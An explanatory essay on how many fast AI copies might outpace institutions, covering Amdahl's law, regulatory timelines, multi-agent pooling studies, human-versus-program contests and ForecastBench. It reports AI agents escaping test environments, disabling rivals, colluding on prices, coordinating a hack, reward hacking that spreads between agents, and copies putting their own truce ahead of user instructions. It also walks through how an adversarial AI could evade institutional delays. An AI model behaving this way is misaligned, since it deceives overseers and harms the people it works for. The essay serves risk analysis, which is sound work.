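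### Amdahl's law and a test on AI teams

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard account of what extra workers can and cannot speed up in 1967. If a fraction *p* of a job can be divided among *s* workers and the rest must be done in sequence, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The fraction of a job that must be done in sequence, 1 − *p*, limits how much adding workers can speed it up. If 95% of the job can be divided among workers, no number of them can make it more than 20 times as fast, and a thousand already make it 19.6 times as fast. If only half can be divided, the limit is twice as fast. The formula leaves out time spent on coordination, so real teams should do worse.

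In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues tested teams of one to five copies of the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had a programming job with twenty parts, such as building a library of mathematical functions. In the most divisible version, eighteen parts were independent. In another, ten parts formed a chain, each depending on the one before. In the least divisible version, sixteen parts depended on one another.

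When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the results followed Amdahl's law fairly well. Teams gained most on the divisible jobs and almost nothing on the most serial ones. The typical speedup on the divisible jobs was about 2.2, significantly below the law's limit, although the shortfall was not significant for Claude's teams alone. On the serial jobs, teams used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single copy to finish 1.13 times as fast.

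Teams that had to divide the work themselves did much worse than teams with assigned parts. Their median speedup was 0.88, compared with 1.36, so the typical self-organized team was slower than one copy alone. Copies overwrote one another's files and started on parts that depended on work not yet done. The median number of failed software tests rose from 4 to 19. However, self-organized teams lost less time waiting for their slowest member, because fast copies could take over work from slow ones.

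Five copies working on small programming jobs differ greatly from a thousand working on a real project, and newer models may organize themselves better. But the limit on speedup depends on which steps must wait for others, not on how good the models are. An adversary can get around this limit by having a thousand copies prepare a thousand separate operations, even if they cannot plan one operation a thousand times as fast. It can also give them large jobs that divide well. Genewein and colleagues mention one such job, in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

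### A 100-day task

Suppose a task would take one person 100 days. Of these, 80 are thinking that many workers can share, 15 are thinking that must happen in sequence, and 5 are spent waiting for the outside world, perhaps for a delivery or a laboratory result. With *N* workers who each think *v* times as fast as a person, the task takes

80/(*N* × *v*) + 15/*v* + 5 days,

if coordination costs nothing.

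| Workers | Shared thinking | Serial thinking | Waiting | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| 20 people | 4 | 15 | 5 | 24 |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 0.08 | 15 | 5 | 20.1 |
| One copy at 50 times human speed | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5 | 6.9 |
| 10 copies at 50 times human speed | 0.16 | 0.3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 copies at 50 times human speed | 0.002 | 0.3 | 5 | 5.3 |

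Fifty times human speed is an assumption about future systems. At that speed, a thousand copies would finish the thinking they can share in just over two minutes and the serial thinking in about seven hours, then wait five days, for a total of 5.3 days. A single fast copy would finish much sooner than a thousand slow ones, and going from 10 fast copies to 1,000 would save less than four hours.

The thousand fast copies have 2,500 times the raw thinking capacity of the 20 people, but they finish only about 4.5 times as fast. If the same task took place entirely on computers and the waiting shrank from five days to an hour, the copies would need about eight hours and the people 19 days, making the copies more than 50 times as fast. The amount of waiting in a plan may therefore matter more to an institution than the number of copies it faces.

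### How long institutions take

Institutions also spend much of their time waiting. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 federal rules it examined had taken about four years on average to complete, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. Agencies usually give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, and a new rule generally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication. A federal civil case that goes to trial usually takes two to three years to get there.

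Emergency powers are far quicker. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, without hearing the other side, though it normally lapses after 14 days. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second fatal crash. US stock exchanges stop trading automatically for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day.

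The European Commission's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 show how fast a regulator has acted on AI. On August 2, as The Next Web reported, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, according to The Next Web's account of a Euronews report, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

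That report came 124 days after the new powers began, and a formal investigation only begins a case. Some lawyers also argue that the law exempts testing done for research, which could cause more delay. The comparison with an adversary is imperfect, because the Commission was collecting information from companies that could be expected to answer its letters, not trying to stop an attack in progress.

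An adversary that thinks 50 times as fast as a person would have far more time to plan during each of these steps:

| Institutional step | Time taken | Thinking time at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average rule in the 2009 US study | 4 years | 200 years |
| US federal civil case, filing to trial | 2–3 years | 100–150 years |
| European Commission, August 2 to December 4, 2026 | 124 days | 17 years |
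| Grounding of the 737 MAX | 3 days | 5 months |
| Temporary restraining order | up to a day | up to 50 days |
| Automatic halt on US stock exchanges | 15 minutes | 12.5 hours |

AI may let institutions shorten some of these times, but faster drafting does not help with a comment period, which exists to give people outside the agency time to respond.

### When speed decides a conflict

Speed matters most when the faster side can act repeatedly before the slower side responds, and when its actions are hard to undo. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was a 376-byte program that copied itself from one computer to another. David Moore and colleagues found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The worm had no intelligence, but it spread too fast for any committee to meet and stop it. Machines were protected if their owners had installed a security patch that Microsoft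 had released six months earlier.

Warning signs protect an institution less if the adversary can wait for a good moment, because the institution may have only hours to act even if it has had years to think about the threat. Karnofsky compares an AI revolt to civil wars, in which people often go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to act together.

Physical steps slow both the AI and the institutions opposing it. A faster mind can design a factory sooner, but it still has to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive. Careful planning can remove some of these steps or run several at once, so a human plan gives an upper estimate of the physical delay.

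Speed can also give an adversary little advantage when it needs someone else's consent, but that depends on what happens if the institution does nothing. When Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide, US law let an application take effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted, so she had to keep finding it incomplete. Congress changed the law in 1962, and a company now has to wait for the agency's approval. Under a rule like that, an adversary has to wait however quickly it thinks. But most things people do online go ahead unless someone stops them, so a slow institution may find out only afterwards. Even where consent is necessary, a fast adversary can approach many officials at once and needs only one to agree, unless the rules require several.

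Institutions can also create delays deliberately. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes as trading programs sold to one another. An automatic control then paused trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds, after which its price began to recover. The pause was too short for people to discuss anything, but it gave buyers time to return. Banks use the same idea when they hold large transfers for a day, as do laboratories that require two signatures before shipping a pathogen.

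A pause stops the adversary from acting but not from thinking, so its lead in thinking keeps growing. Delays therefore work best when the people using them already know what to check for, and when every route to the same result is delayed. A bank's one-day hold on large transfers achieves little if an AI can send the money as ten thousand small payments from separate accounts.

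## Whether copies of one AI pool as well as different people do

A thousand copies of an AI can do a lot of work, but they do not have the judgment of a thousand different people. Human groups are more accurate when their members know different things and make different mistakes. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. However, they can also cooperate in ways that people cannot.

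### What copies might do better

Many inefficiencies in human organizations arise because people have separate minds and careers. Copies of an AI could avoid many of these, since a new copy can start with everything an experienced one has learned. Copies have no pay or rank to compete for unless someone introduces such incentives. If they also share one goal, they don't need auditors to stop individual copies from putting their own interests first.

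Genewein and colleagues suggest that faster communication could also change how a group of AI copies organizes itself. Human organizations have many layers of management partly because one person can listen to only a few others. An AI chief executive might hear from every worker directly. It could also train one copy as a specialist and duplicate it whenever demand rose, while a human firm has to train each specialist separately.

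Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a case in which copies worked well together. Researchers gave 45 copies of one model a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. All 45 had the same instructions, but they built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. Copies of Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, compared with 21 found by copies that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code.

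That comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group used about four times as much text and found roughly half of its flaws in places where the separate copies had not been told to look. Where both searched, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of text. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so much of the benefit seems to have come from letting the copies choose where to search.

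The arguments for and against copies both start from the fact that they have the same weights. Anthropic found that when 30 copies started on a software project at the same moment, 18 gave their part exactly the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several copies chose the same title for their first story. These matches are harmless, but if one copy overlooks an alarm in a bank's computer system, the others will probably overlook it too.

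Genewein and colleagues think that human groups owe their intelligence mainly to working in parallel and to having members with different specialties. Copies of one AI can clearly work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues call it "an open research question" whether a uniform group gains anything beyond that.

### How many independent judges thirty copies are worth

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried to measure this. They took the standard formula for the effective number of independent judges and allowed the correlation in it to weaken as the group grows:

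correlation = *c* × *N*^(−β)

effective number = *N* / (1 + *c* (*N* − 1) *N*^(−β)).

Here *N* is the number of copies, *c* sets how similar their answers are, and β sets how quickly the similarity fades in larger groups. The value of β determines which of three patterns the group follows. With *c* = 0.5, for example, the formula gives:

| β | Pattern | 30 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
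|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hard ceiling at 1/*c* | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | Growth, but ever more slowly | 4.2 | 11 | 63 |
| 1 | Growth in proportion to *N* | 20 | 667 | 667,000 |

In the middle pattern, an adversary could still buy more independent answers, but at a steeply rising price.

The main experiments used up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each copy answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it saw the other copies' previous answers before revising. In a second condition it saw only its own previous answer, and in a third it saw answers to unrelated questions as a placebo.

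On a set of 724 hard multiple-choice questions, β was zero and the ceiling was about 1.2, so thirty debating copies offered hardly more variety than one. Debate did not cause this, because the copies' agreement was already about 0.97, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, before they saw one another's answers.

Debate did more damage on arithmetic problems, where copies could write any number. Their agreement rose from only 0.51 to 0.78 after they saw one another's answers. Thirty debating copies were worth about 1.8 by this measure, while thirty that revised without seeing relevant answers from others were worth about 6.

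Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the loss with a simple model. In each round, every copy that disagrees with the most common answer looks at *k* others, and each one that holds the common answer has a chance *a* of winning it over. When most copies already agree, the remaining disagreement after *t* rounds is roughly

initial disagreement × (1 − *a*)^(*kt*).

If the initial disagreement is 0.5 and *a* is 10%, then looking at five others in each of two rounds reduces it to 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17, and so does looking at two others in each of five rounds. The experiments roughly confirmed that only the number of others seen per round multiplied by the number of rounds matters, especially after the first round. Keeping the copies' answers independent therefore requires limiting their total contact.

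The debates did not make the teams more accurate than copies that simply thought again. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from about 10% to between 26% and 28%, but copies that saw only their own earlier answers gained slightly more than the debaters. The one change that raised the ceiling was to mix models from three different developers:

| Test | Copies of the small model | Copies of a model four times larger | Mix of three small models |
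|---|---|---|---|
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Arithmetic problems | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

These figures, calculated as 1/*c*, are the ceilings on the effective number for teams that debate. Mixing models raised the ceilings by about half, but β stayed near zero, so large mixed teams still gained little from their size.

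The figures for answer variety make copies look somewhat worse than they are. Some ceiling was inevitable on the multiple-choice tests, because with four options the measure cannot exceed four, however many independent judges there are. A team of perfect judges would also score just 1, because they would all give the same correct answer. Five copies of one reasoning model scored 1.02, but that model was right 87% of the time on its own. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured whether the copies were right and wrong on the same questions, and again found a hard ceiling, even on the arithmetic problems.

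The researchers mostly tested models with between 7 and 32 billion weights, far smaller than the best current ones. The larger models agreed more, so making models bigger seems unlikely to solve the problem by itself. The researchers didn't give people the same questions. Thirty people would also make some of the same mistakes as one another, and the study doesn't show how many independent judges they would count as.

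### Why ten teams of ten beat one team of a hundred

Low variety matters less when a computer can test every answer and keep the best. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Qwen3.8-27B twelve such tasks, including speeding up programs for graphics chips, writing formal proofs and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. Each copy worked for twelve hours. Copies on the same team shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles.

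Ten teams of ten copies beat the best of 100 copies working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. The researchers also ran a single team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%. The large team's score fell on all four tasks as it grew from 64 copies to 100.

Wang and colleagues explain these results with the formula that Robert Miles used for a group's best idea, which puts the expected best of *N* independent attempts at about

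mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln *N*).

Teamwork can raise the mean, while making more attempts raises the second term. A team of ten uses as much compute as ten separate copies, so teams make a tenth as many attempts on the same compute. The loss is smaller than that suggests, because the second term grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of attempts.

One task, which involved classifying the points of a network, shows how this works. A single copy scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten scored 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The square-root formula is only accurate for very large numbers, so it is better to use the exact values here: the best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten lies 1.54 above it. The expected results are then:

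- 100 separate copies: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The teams should therefore score about 13% higher, and they scored 17% higher. One team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gets no benefit from chance variation and must rely on a higher mean. The bell-curve model correctly predicted whether teams or separate copies would do better on nine of the twelve tasks. It failed mostly where many attempts scored near zero or just below a maximum.

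In one run, six of eight teammates submitted a peer's new best solution as their own within ten minutes. Such sharing spreads a good idea quickly, but Wang and colleagues think it also makes a large team settle on one approach too soon. They ran each size of large team only one to five times, so the evidence for that explanation is thin. In the teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts, so some of the decline could be due to the software.

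An adversary would do better to keep groups of copies partly separate. On the browser task, ten teams scored about 17% higher than the best of 100 separate copies. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who tests only single copies may underestimate what the same model can do in teams. On the network task, doubling one copy's session from six hours to twelve raised its average score by less than a point, while adding a teammate for six hours raised it by 5.4 points.

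### When more copies make a team worse

Whether teams of AI agents help depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and organization. Each had the same tools and total computing power. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. But every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones.

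Adding agents usually reduced performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained only 37% of the variation in results. If it holds in general, stronger models will gain less from teamwork on any given task, and an adversary will need harder tasks to benefit from running many copies.

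Errors also spread through a team. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams whose members worked without checking one another multiplied errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator who checked the work. Wang and colleagues found, by contrast, that a manager made teams worse on all three tasks where they tried one. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored below the average team without a manager. The results probably differ because Wang's tasks came with an automatic scorer, so the manager was not needed to catch mistakes. Workers under a manager also had to wait for instructions and could not talk to one another.

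Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications, and found that each agent used the least text when there were about eight. This doesn't measure the quality of the applications, but it suggests that coordination also takes up a growing share of the effort as groups get larger.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether copies of a model help one another when helping has no downside for the helper. Ten copies each held some of 100 facts and needed four particular facts to finish each task. Their instructions were to maximize the group's total revenue. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of the achievable number of tasks, while copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 17%.

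The researchers then automated half of each exchange to find out why. When every request for a fact succeeded automatically, copies of o3 reached 95%. When the requests went out automatically but the copies decided whether to answer them, they reached only 15%. The copies understood the job but withheld facts from each other as rivals, even though they had no salaries. One described a fact in its private notes as "a great bargaining chip". A small payment for sharing nearly tripled their output.

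The paper also reports that when teams grew from 10 copies to 20, efficiency fell from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 89.6% to 20.4% for DeepSeek-R1. However, the 10-copy and 20-copy figures appear to measure different things. The 10-copy figures are the share of ready tasks that the copies submitted, while the 20-copy figures for all eight models equal the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the most that 20 copies could complete.

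Counting tasks completed per copy gives a fairer comparison. That number fell from 8.4 to 4.1 for DeepSeek-R1, though with wide margins of error. It fell from 7.5 to 6.1 for GPT-5-mini and from 16.1 to 14.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and rose slightly for o3. So efficiency may have collapsed for one of the eight models, and it fell moderately for most of the others. Total output rose for every model except DeepSeek-R1. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

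Newer models still have trouble combining private facts. Anthropic gave groups of four copies hidden-profile problems, on which human groups also tend to choose badly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single copy given all the facts was nearly always right.

A better-organized group of copies could avoid this failure by giving all the facts to one copy. The agents in these experiments exchanged written messages, much as people do. None of the studies tested copies that merge their memories or share what they learn by updating their weights, which may be where copies differ most from people. The poor results therefore reflect how copies collaborate today and may not hold for copies that share memories or learning in these ways.

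### More attempts, but little extra judgment

The findings on debate and on parallel teams are consistent if finding an answer is treated separately from recognizing it. Suppose a copy has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in a bank's software and can easily test whether the flaw is real. A hundred independent attempts would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding one. Typically 95 of the copies would fail, but one success is enough.

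Shared blind spots still limit how much extra copies help. Suppose that each copy has a 10% chance of finding a flaw at half of all banks, and that the other half have only the kind of flaws the model never notices. A single copy succeeds 5% of the time on average, but a hundred copies succeed at only about half the banks, and a million would do no better. This limit protects a particular bank much more than it protects the banking system, since an attacker free to choose its target can move on to another bank.

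Suppose the copies have to decide whether an inspector believes their cover story. They cannot test the answer without risking exposure, so they can only compare opinions. If they all misread the same inspectors, a vote of a thousand copies is no more reliable than one copy. Their agreement might even be dangerous to the adversary if it took that agreement as confirmation. Forecasts have the same problem, because nobody can check them until the outcome is known.

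On some tasks, a vote can find the right answer even when most copies are wrong, because the wrong answers differ from one another. For example, if 20% of the copies add a list of numbers correctly and no single wrong sum is as common, the correct sum wins the vote. A shared misconception removes this advantage because it leads many copies to the same wrong answer.

Giving copies different information also helps, as it did in Han's card puzzles. A thousand copies in a thousand offices would gather different facts, but they might all misinterpret a fact in the same way. People in those offices would differ, at least somewhat, in both the facts they gathered and how they misinterpreted them.

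An adversary could seek more varied judgment by adding models from other developers, as in the mixed teams of Bertalanič and Fortuna, but it may be less able to trust them. Those models might not share its goal, and one of them could refuse to help, or could report the plan, as a human accomplice might. The adversary could instead train its own copies into different specialists, if the training did not change their goals.

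### Whether copies want the same thing

The case for trust among copies runs as follows:

1. Copies of a model have identical weights.
2. The weights determine what the model pursues.
3. All copies therefore pursue the same thing.
4. Agents that pursue the same thing will work together.

The second step leaves out that a copy's behavior also depends on its instructions, its memory and what it has recently seen. The fourth step fails if the goal refers to the copy itself. Two copies that each want to keep running have the same kind of goal, but they will compete if there is only one computer to run on. Copies that both want a certain company to succeed, for example, don't have this conflict.

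To test how copies of one model behave when their instructions conflict, Anthropic researchers told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. One copy planned to disguise its software as a rival's.

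Copies of Mythos 5, the newest model, eventually agreed to a truce in 98% of 120 runs, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. This was a sensible way to end the conflict, but it meant the copies put an agreement among themselves ahead of their instructions. An institution that hoped to control copies by assigning them to opposing sides could not rely on them to stay opposed.

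Copies have also cooperated when they were supposed to compete. When Anthropic placed three to eight of them in a pricing game as rival sellers and gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they matched one another's publicly listed prices to the penny. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the copies all betrayed one another at the same time and earned less as a result. Their similarity made them predictable to one another, which helped them in the pricing game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

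Agents have also coordinated harmfully outside such games. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. Anderson warns that a situation that prompts one copy to misbehave may prompt many copies to do so at once, and that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

Still, copies in the same situation do not always make the same choice. Google DeepMind asked 100 agents running on the same Gemini model to prove mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a way to fool the program that checked the proofs, and others learned the trick from a shared library. About 9% of the agents cheated readily, and 5% cheated after first refusing. Another 24% objected, such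 as by warning others or complaining to the organizers, and the rest never noticed.

Each agent had a different mathematical persona and saw different messages, which was apparently enough to make some copies of the same model cheat and others report the cheating. A conspiracy of copies could therefore leak, as human ones do. But these agents had no secret long-term goal. Copies of a misaligned AI whose goal stayed the same in every context would be far more united, and none of these experiments tested such an AI.

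### How a fault spreads from copy to copy

Copies can also change one another's behavior while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents were told not to write code just to get past the test, and to report any task they could not complete. In the team experiments, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

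Vaid then changed individual details to find out why. Some agents saw no cheating but read that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of these, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 who did not read this. This suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission. They may also have learned a cheating method that worked from the example, since many copied a cheat labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

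The habit sometimes carried over to new work. When agents started a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore came from the conversation rather than the weights, and restarting the agent largely removed it. If an adversary duplicated a copy along with its full memory, the new copy would have the habit too.

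Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated grew from 11% to 30% within three rounds, even though nothing was labeled "accepted". Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents copied the cheat, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

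How copies respond to a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may change with the setting. Copies of one model can resist cheating as uniformly as they can cheat, so the choice of model is unusually important when thousands of copies work together.

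This kind of influence could help or hurt an adversary. One copy that found a way around a rule could quickly win over the others, even if they had not plotted beforehand. But copies that learn to fool a grader could also fool the adversary's own checks and report failed attacks as successful.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. In teams with one cheater and no "accepted" labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning in the team's chat, and 2 did after two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a single warning.

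## Contests between pooled humans and machines

In a few public contests, groups of people have competed against a single opponent stronger than any member, first a chess champion and later a program. Games and forecasts have exact scores, so they measure the value of pooling more cleanly than a regulator's record does. They also have fixed rules, and each side knows its opponent's identity and goal.

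### Crowds against a chess champion

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, one of the strongest chess players in history, played one game on the internet against anyone who wanted to join. Microsoft hosted it, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Four young experts published recommendations, participants argued about them on a forum, and the World team played whichever move received the most votes. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

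Voting was probably the least important part of the World team's method. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old adviser, suggested an unexpected queen move on move 10, and the crowd followed her recommendations until about move 50. She and her helpers collected the best ideas from the forum and from grandmasters who sent in analysis, and kept a shared record of possible continuations. The team worked more like a drug review than like Condorcet's jury, because many people searched for ideas, a few organized what they found, and voters mostly approved the result.

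Krush's chess rating was more than 400 points below Kasparov's. The standard rating formula predicts that a player who is *d* points weaker will score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. With *d* = 400, that is about 0.09. The World seems to have played well above the level of its most influential member, although having about a day for each move would have helped any weaker player, and one loss cannot show how far above.

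The arrangement worked less well near the end. A delay kept one of Krush's recommendations off the voting page, and the crowd chose a different move. Microsoft later threw out a vote that would have given away the World's queen, because it suspected ballot stuffing. The forum was also public, so Kasparov could have read his opponents' plans.

In 2025 the website Chess.com organized a similar game between Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, and about 143,000 people. They played freestyle chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the main pieces so that memorized openings help little. Each side had a day per move. The World team forced a draw after 32 moves by repeating the position.

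When Carlsen drew with a crowd voting on Chess.com, a free phone program could already beat any human. Chess.com's rules forbid such help, but the site could hardly monitor every voter at home, and a minority of cheats could have decided the moves. If 20% of voters copied a program's choice and the rest split evenly among five other moves, each of those five would get 16% and the program's move would win. There is no good evidence of how many voters cheated, so the draw does not establish that a crowd of unaided people can draw with Carlsen.

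### Professional teams against game programs

Human teams have done worse against machines. In May 2017, five leading Chinese Go professionals (Chen Yaoye, Zhou Ruiyang, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue and Tang Weixing) played as a team against AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China. They could discuss every move but resigned after 254. In the same week, AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

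The five played only one game as a team, so nobody can tell whether they played better together than Ke Jie did alone. They had a few hours to decide more than a hundred moves. They had also learned from much the same games and teachers, so they probably shared many blind spots.

In a poker match earlier that year, the human players pooled what they had learned instead of voting on moves. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over twenty days against four professionals who specialized in the game. The professionals played separately, but every evening they compared notes and planned which of the program's weaknesses to probe the next day, often with unusual bet sizes.

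Libratus also improved overnight. It had computed its basic strategy in advance using a limited set of bet sizes. After each day's play, part of the program identified the bets that had exposed the biggest gaps in this strategy and calculated better responses to them. A weakness the professionals found one day might therefore be gone the next. Libratus could improve in this way without studying its opponents' weaknesses.

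Libratus finished ahead by $1,766,250 in chips, or about $15 a hand in a game where the larger compulsory bet was $100. The organizers dealt each set of cards twice with the sides reversed to reduce the role of luck. A lead that large would hardly ever arise by chance. In a similar match in 2015, four professionals finished ahead of Claudico, an earlier program from the same university.

Poker is a closer model of conflict than chess or Go because it includes hidden cards and bluffing. But the professional players knew the rules, saw every bet, and could test the program thousands of times at no personal risk, while a regulator may get only one chance to learn how an adversary responds.

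Human teams no longer compete seriously with the best programs at these games. The top chess programs have ratings around 3,600 on computer lists, compared with Carlsen's peak of 2,882. The two scales are not exactly comparable, but under the Elo formula, a human rated 700 points below a program would be expected to score about 0.02 points per game. Pooling would have to improve a team's play enormously to close that gap.

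One exception shows that a program can be much stronger than people on average and still have a serious gap in its play. Researchers at the safety organization FAR AI and their colleagues trained a second program to look for flaws in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. More than a million games revealed that KataGo missed the danger when an opponent slowly surrounded one of its groups of stones in a large loop. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 without a computer's help during play. Finding the flaw took a machine and unlimited practice against an opponent that never changed, whereas Libratus would have started to repair such a flaw the same night.

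### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Forecasting now offers more useful evidence than games do, because people and machines are still close in forecasting ability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran tournaments that identified superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. He is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters.

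Each round has 500 questions. Half come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. To score a forecast, the institute squares the distance between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With adjustments for the difficulty of the questions, it converts the average squared error *B* into an index:

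100 × (1 − √*B*).

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports forecasting scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people, and a little over 61 for general-purpose language models. Perfect foresight would score 100, and always answering 50%, which gives an average squared error of 0.25, would score 50, so even the best humans and machines are closer to guessing than to perfection.

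The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These comparisons did not detect a difference, but that does not show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

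Both sides of this comparison pool forecasts. The human score comes from the median forecast of 39 superforecasters. Cassi's system divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning before it gives a final probability.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the announcement eight days later. Good Judgment is a company that grew out of Tetlock's research and sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its objections still have some force:

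- The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answer newer questions.
- They worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although a large randomized trial had found that teams beat individuals.
- Many questions concern things that anyone can look up in a database, unlike the unfamiliar problems that clients bring.
- AI systems may simply repeat the market prices they see. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions.

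The second objection matters most for comparing institutions with AI. Taking a median lets individual errors cancel, but it leaves out what people gain by explaining their reasons to one another. The 2024 score therefore probably understates what a well-run team of superforecasters could do, though nobody knows by how much. AI systems have also improved since then.

The institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026. In mid-October, Harford reported that the institute was still gathering new human forecasts. Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same flaw as before if the superforecasters again answer once and work alone.

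### What the market price contributes

ForecastBench shows participants the current market price for every question that comes from a market. It therefore gives them a forecast that many people have already made together. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used 423,396 forecasts to work out how much the participants added to that price. The scores below are for market questions only, as of August 2026:

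| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price shown | 70.9 |
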